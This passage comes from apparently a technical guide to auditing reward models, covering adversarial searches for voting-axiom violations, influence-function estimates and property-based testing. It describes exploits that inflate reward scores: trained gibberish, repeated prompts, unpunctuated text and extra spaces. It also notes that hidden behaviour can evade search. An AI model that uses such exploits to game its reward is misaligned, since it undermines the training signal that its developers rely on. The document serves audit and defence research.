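If a developer trains only the last linear layer and fully minimises the penalised loss, convexity guarantees that y's lead over z cannot shrink. Retraining to test that lead would only check the code and the optimiser. The auditor should instead use the runs to test y's leads over other responses, which have no such guarantee.

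When the whole network trains, the theorem covers only the minimum nearest to the old one, and only for a comparison with a small weight. Retraining from a new initialization may reach a different minimum. The loss may also be flat in some directions, for example if adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. H then has no inverse, so the formula does not apply without a penalty or some other way of fixing those directions. How far the gap can shrink under these conditions has to be found by experiment.

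Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and neither the local theorem nor the convex one also covers the resulting model. A small enough step on "y over z" alone widens y's lead, but later steps on other comparisons can reverse the gain, so a label's effect may depend on when training reaches it. An auditor should add the labels at random positions in the data and repeat the runs with different positions and seeds.

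An auditor could test this by taking a response y that currently ranks first for its prompt, adding labels in which y beats some response z, and retraining alongside a control group. As in the clone tests, this would need enough runs to allow for seed noise. The auditor would record y's rank and its leads over z and the closest rivals. The first-order formula can help the auditor choose which z to try.

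Tests should vary the number of added labels, because passing with one number does not rule out failing with a larger one. In the three-response example, y's lead over u shrinks from the first added label onwards, but y does not lose first place until the fifth. A test that added one label and checked only the winner would therefore have passed.

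## Adversarial search for violations

An auditor who wants to know whether an axiom ever fails can look for violations directly instead of drawing cases at random. A simple adversarial search is to calculate which extra labels should hurt a response most and test those first. One confirmed counterexample shows that the reward model violates the axiom, regardless of how the auditor found it or which distribution of cases is of interest. A search that finds no violation proves little unless it covered every case.

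Search can find faults that random sampling would almost never reveal. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2, to score 800 strings of random tokens, eight for each of 100 prompts. None scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They then trained a language model to produce gibberish that this reward model scores highly. All 800 of its outputs beat GPT-5's answers, averaging 43.8 against 17.5. On a second reward model, the share of strings that beat GPT-5's answers rose from 1% for random strings to between 93% and 98% for the trained model's gibberish, depending on the version of the search.

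The two results don't conflict, because the first is about random strings and the second is about strings chosen for their high scores.

### Searching with one trained model

For unanimity, the search has four steps.

1. Write the violation as a number to maximise. For two responses to the same prompt, this is the score of the response that every voter considers worse, minus the score of the better one. Any value above the chosen margin is a violation.
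2. Propose pairs that raise this number.
3. Confirm that every voter really does prefer the response with the lower score.
4. Shrink the case by removing whatever can go without ending the violation.

Auditors commonly propose pairs in three ways. An auditor with access to the weights can use the gradient to find which small changes to the input would raise the number fastest. Without the weights, the auditor can mutate texts at random, keep the best and mutate those again. A language model can also read scored responses, guess what the reward model scores highly and write new candidates. The 28 fixed alterations that Wu and colleagues applied to benchmark texts are also a search, but earlier scores don't guide later candidates.

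The third step matters because a search that can change the worse response freely can most easily raise the number by improving that response until it deserves its high score. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, therefore count a response as a failure only if it clearly belongs to the preferred or the rejected class and its score contradicts that class. To find good responses with low scores, they start from a language model trained to write good ones. At each word, they choose from the language model's most likely continuations the one that the reward model scores lowest, with some allowance for fluency. To find bad responses with high scores, they do the reverse with a model trained on flipped preferences.

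Random changes and prompts based on listed attributes also found bad responses with high scores, but not good responses with low scores. An auditor who searches in only one direction can therefore miss half of the possible unanimity violations.

Shrinking a counterexample makes it easier to check and explain. Hollender and Kraiczy shrank the six-response construction of Ge and colleagues to four responses by hand, since copying one response is enough to reverse a unanimous preference. Shrinking does not always work. In one version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the full 2,048-token outputs scored above 30 on average, but cutting the last 256 tokens lowered the average to about 7, well below GPT-5's answers. A tester should therefore rescore each shortened case and recheck the premise.

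### What recent searches have found

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model as a cheap stand-in for human judgement. They trained a language model to write responses that maximise

r₁(response) − λ · r₂(response)

where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is the second one and λ is above 1. The response must also score higher under r₁ than an ordinary response to the prompt does on average. Both details matter. In a simulated setting where a third reward model played the part of human judgement, the search succeeded 93% of the time under a strict criterion. With equal weights on the two reward models it succeeded 16% of the time, and without the minimum score it never did. Equal weights probably let the search settle on responses that both models score highly and only one scores very highly.

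They then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the judge preferred the response in a pair that the reward model scored lower. People judged 50 pairs per method, and two language models judged the responses to 128 prompts.

| Reward model under attack | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
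| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

With human judges, swapping words for synonyms succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time, and training a language model against the reward model for too long succeeded 18% to 24% of the time.

The middle row shows that the results depend heavily on who checks the premise. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the language models sometimes misjudged the same responses as the reward model. The human figures are not exact rates of unanimity violations either, because some voter might still prefer a response that a few annotators consider worse. This is a minor worry for the faults Bukharin and colleagues describe. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

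Each attack worked mainly on the model it was built for. Some transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) ran a similar test on process reward models, which score the steps of a solution instead of the whole answer. It optimised token sequences on eight solutions to competition problems, then appended them to eight solutions to the following year's problems. On one model, Qwen-7B, the sequences reached high rewards on the first set but did not raise rewards on the second.

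A counterexample shows that a reward model violates the axiom even if it doesn't transfer to other models, but transfer helps to locate the cause. If the same pair produces a violation in several reward models trained on the same data with different seeds, the data or the training procedure is probably at fault. If it produces a violation in only one, the cause may be specific to that training run.

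A single strange pair is also hard for a developer to act on. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead searches for biases that can be described in a sentence. A language model reads responses with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain the high scores. Other language models rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations of them and repeats.

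On questions about political figures, the reward model gave a higher reward to text with triple spaces between words than to the same text with normal spacing. Each such pair is a candidate violation of unanimity, since presumably no voter prefers the extra spaces. The search found these pairs through a chain of such variations. One sampled response contained a typing error, so the language model first proposed spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward. It then proposed repeated words, which lowered the reward further, then extra spaces between words, which raised it, and then triple spaces.

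A search over many attributes will also find some that look harmful by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the remaining attributes on fresh prompts with three different rewriting models. Of 17 candidates, 10 passed for both the reward model and the judge. A bias can also depend on the topic. The same reward model scored responses about the same with or without lists on a broad mix of prompts, but gave lists 2.3 extra points when users asked for a how-to guide.

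Such searches can start from little data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) began with 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, used altered responses to filter the explanations, and identified six suspected faults, including biases toward padded elaboration and prestigious language.

### Searching over preference datasets

Testing independence of clones or monotonicity requires comparing two training runs, so the search has to vary the preference data. Trying every change is infeasible. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that measuring the exact effect of removing each comparison takes one training run per comparison, plus one on the full data. For 100,000 comparisons, that is 100,001 runs, without testing any combination of removals.

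Influence functions estimate these effects without retraining. The auditor applies the first-order formula from the discussion of monotonicity to every possible label and any score difference of interest, ranks the changes by estimated effect, and retrains only for the top few.

In the linear example with responses y at (1, 0) and u at (0, 0), y initially scores 0.28 and ranks first, while u always scores 0. Suppose the auditor may add one label in which y beats one of four other responses, and wants to know which label would lower y's score the most.

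| Features of the response that y beats | Estimated change in y's score | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| (3, 2) | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| (2, 1) | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| (0, 1) | +0.17 | +0.13 |

The estimates rank the four labels correctly, but the largest estimate is twice the true change. According to the estimate for the response at (4, 2), one label would lower y's score to −0.12, below u's, which would violate the voting axiom. After retraining with that label, y's score is 0.09 and y stays first. It loses first place only after three such labels.

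A search for clone violations can use the same estimates. An exact copy of a response repeats all of that response's comparisons, so its estimated effect is the sum of the effects of repeating each one. In the election with ten annotators, B leads C by 0.14, and a duplicate of A reverses them. The estimates predict that copying B would raise B's lead over C by 0.23, copying C would raise it by 0.25, and copying A would lower it by 0.48. The auditor would therefore try A first, and retraining would confirm the reversal, although the lead would fall by 0.37 rather than the estimated 0.48.

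Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, ran such a search on real votes. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry score per model to users' votes. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, they looked for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader and found that two votes were enough. There are about 1.65 billion pairs of votes, so a random search would have had little chance of finding this pair quickly. Ranking votes by influence took less than three minutes on a personal computer for a dataset of about this size. For MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert annotators, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader.

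Huang and colleagues refit the scores without the chosen votes before reporting a change, so every change they report is real. They warn that the search can miss other changes. The estimates treat each vote separately, so the search could miss a group of votes that matters only in combination.

The Chatbot Arena result doesn't violate monotonicity, because the two removed votes were losses by the second-placed model to much weaker ones, and removing a model's losses should help it. To look for violations, an auditor would allow only changes that ought to help a response, such as extra wins, and rank them by how much they are estimated to hurt it. Huang and colleagues also recount a finding relevant to clones. On leaderboards that rank by mean win rate, a variant of the Borda count, a developer can raise a model's rank by entering many slightly weaker models.

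### How accurate influence estimates are for reward models

Chatbot Arena's ranking has one free score per language model, so the auditor can refit it in seconds. A neural reward model has millions or billions of weights, so the formula requires inverting an enormous matrix, and researchers can only approximate the inverse.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such an approximation on a reward model built from Llama-3-8B. In one experiment, they flipped 6.6% of the labels on 15,000 comparisons to favour longer responses, and in another they flipped 4.2% to favour more flattering ones. They then estimated how much each label harmed the model's predictions on a small set of trustworthy comparisons. Given one flipped and one unflipped label, the estimates ranked the flipped one as more harmful 80% of the time for length and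 71% for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the original data, human annotators judged 47 of the 100 labels with the highest estimated harm to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. Such a shortlist greatly reduces the checking needed, though more than half of its entries are not errors. The choice of trustworthy comparisons also matters, since the 80% fell to 62% when they came from a different dataset.

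Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, checked influence rankings by retraining a small reward model, Llama-3.2-1B, using a dataset of about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10% of comparisons that influence functions ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. They also tried gradient similarity, a cruder measure that ignores the curvature of the loss. It was no better than chance at finding harmful comparisons, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% that it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful left accuracy at about 56%.

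These experiments measure whether the estimates can find bad labels, but an auditor needs to know whether the estimates predict the change in a particular score difference. Min and colleagues say that comparing the estimates with exact influence is computationally infeasible for large language models. The auditor can still make a rough check by choosing twenty label changes at random, retraining for each, and comparing the predicted shifts with the real ones. Each change should involve many labels, because the effect of one label would be too small to distinguish from the noise between training runs.

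Influence estimates currently appear reliable enough for deciding what to retrain first, but too unreliable to count as evidence of a violation. For monotonicity, an auditor could also screen candidates with a single gradient step, as Bareilles and colleagues did with six Llama models, and retrain only for those that fail.

The estimates take little compute. For 100,000 comparisons, Min and colleagues needed 11 hours to compress the gradients and then about 90 seconds to calculate influence. The auditor can then calculate influence on another score difference without compressing the gradients again. Retraining the top candidates takes more compute and brings back seed noise. If ten candidates each get a few runs, the worst result may be due to chance, so the auditor should confirm it with new seeds.

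### Methods from software testing and voting theory

Property-based testing, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised in 2000 with a tool called QuickCheck, searches for violations of general rules in software. A programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and the tool generates random inputs, 100 by default, and reports any that break the property. Later versions also automatically reduce a failing input to a smaller one that still fails. A voting axiom is also a property that should hold for every input, where the inputs are profiles.

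A tool that shrinks profiles sometimes has to delete several ballots at once. In the seventeen-voter election described earlier, extra support makes the winner lose under instant-runoff voting. If every group of voters is doubled, the violation remains with 34 voters. A tool that deletes one ballot at a time can't get from there back to the original seventeen, because it would first have to reach a profile with one extra ballot of a kind already present, and every such profile produces a tie somewhere.

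Random generation leaves most profiles untested. A solver can cover more of them when the rule and the axiom can be written as formulas. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2017) used a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. This search showed that the conflict mentioned earlier between the Condorcet principle and participation begins at twelve voters when there are four alternatives. With eleven voters, the program found a rule that satisfies both. The failure to find a counterexample proves that the rule does so, because the solver accounted for every profile of that size.

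An auditor can get a similar guarantee for a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, if the voters' weights on those features are known. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that such voters' preferences depend only on the direction from one response's features to the other's, so unanimity can be stated for all directions at once. By Farkas's lemma, the reward model satisfies unanimity in every direction if its weights can be obtained by multiplying each voter's weights by a nonnegative number and adding the results. Otherwise, if there are any directions that all the voters like, at least one such direction lowers the reward.

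In the construction of Ge and colleagues, the voters' weights are (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and the fitted weights are about (0.46, 0.02). The only way to combine them is

(0.46, 0.02) = 0.02 · (1, 1) − 0.44 · (−1, 0)

The second multiplier is negative, so a violation must exist. Linear programming can determine whether one exists for thousands of features. But with only a few voters, the fitted weights will almost never be an exact combination of the voters' weights, so some direction will nearly always violate unanimity. The remaining task is to find two real responses that differ enough in that direction to matter.

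Nobody can write the training of a deep network as a formula that a solver could handle. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Higher Income, Larger Loan?*, worked around a similar obstacle for classifiers. They tested monotonicity as a property of the trained model, meaning that raising an input such as income must not worsen the decision. They fit a decision tree to the classifier's outputs and use a solver to find inputs on which the tree violates monotonicity. They then run those inputs through the classifier. If the classifier doesn't violate monotonicity on them, its outputs become new training data for the tree, and the search continues. On 90 classifiers, this method found violations more effectively and efficiently than random and property-based testing.

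The same loop could be used for retraining tests, with the tree replaced by a model that is faster to train than the network, such as a linear reward model on fixed features. Checking each candidate violation would then require a training run of the network. Violations confirmed this way would be real, but finding none in the substitute would not show that the network has none.

### Making a failed search informative

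When a search finds no violations, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak to find them. *UNMASK* (2026) illustrates this problem with a search for superficial features that separate preferred from rejected responses in the RewardBench 2 data. The search did not use a reward model. For several kinds of prompt, it recovered known patterns, such as apologetic wording in the preferred responses to unsafe requests. For prompts with precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. *UNMASK* acknowledges that this could mean either that no such pattern exists or that the search had no way to express it.

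An auditor can measure how well a search finds violations by planting some and counting how many it recovers. In a fixed-model test, the auditor can add a small bonus to the scores of responses with an undesirable trait. In a retraining test, the auditor can insert prompts whose votes resemble the ten-annotator example, after retraining with a copy to confirm that it changes the order. Whoever runs the search should not know what the auditor planted.

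Wang and colleagues tested the first step of their search by changing a reward model's scores for responses that opened with a phrase like "Certainly", contained section headings or contained lists. They then checked whether the language model proposed the right attribute. It often did, even when random noise almost hid the planted effect, but it did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the attribute.

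They conclude that their search probably didn't miss any obvious and widespread bias, but that it didn't find every bias. The first claim rests on three easily recognised attributes and ten trials for each setting. Even ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate of about 70%.

Suppose an auditor plants 50 violations and the search recovers 45. The recovery rate is 90%, with an exact 95% interval from 78% to 97%. If the reward model also had an unplanted violation of the same kinds and equally hard to find, the chance that the search missed it would be about 10%, and possibly as much as 22%. So if the search found no unplanted violations, the auditor has fairly good evidence that no such violation exists. If it found nine, a reasonable guess is that there are ten in all.

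The 90% recovery rate is much weaker evidence about violations that differ from the planted ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted violations involved formatting and 10 involved false statements, and the search recovered all 40 of the first kind and 5 of the second. Its recovery rate for false statements is then 50%, with an interval from 19% to 81%. The experiment provides no estimate for a kind that nobody planted, such as a preference for one dialect over another. People tend to plant the faults they can imagine, and they are likely to have built the search to find those same faults. Planting several very different kinds and reporting each separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

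The report should also give the size of the search, including the number of candidates scored, the prompts they came from, the number of training runs, the computing time, how the premise was checked and the rule for stopping. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a search that found nothing ran for an hour or a month. In the study by Bukharin and colleagues, training one attacking model took about 12 hours on 16 processors. Adding two rounds of attack and retraining tripled the computation of ordinary RLHF, from 224 to 672 processor-hours.

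After those two rounds of adding successful attacks to the training data as rejected responses, their search no longer succeeded, which is good evidence of resistance to this search. But the search depends on the second reward model scoring bad responses low, and they note that it will miss any response that both reward models wrongly score highly. It also considers only text that a language model would naturally write, which excludes the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues later used against other reward models. An auditor should therefore follow a failed search with one that generates candidates differently.

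More computing time cannot solve every case, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a developer can hide some behaviour in a model so that provably no efficient black-box search will find it.
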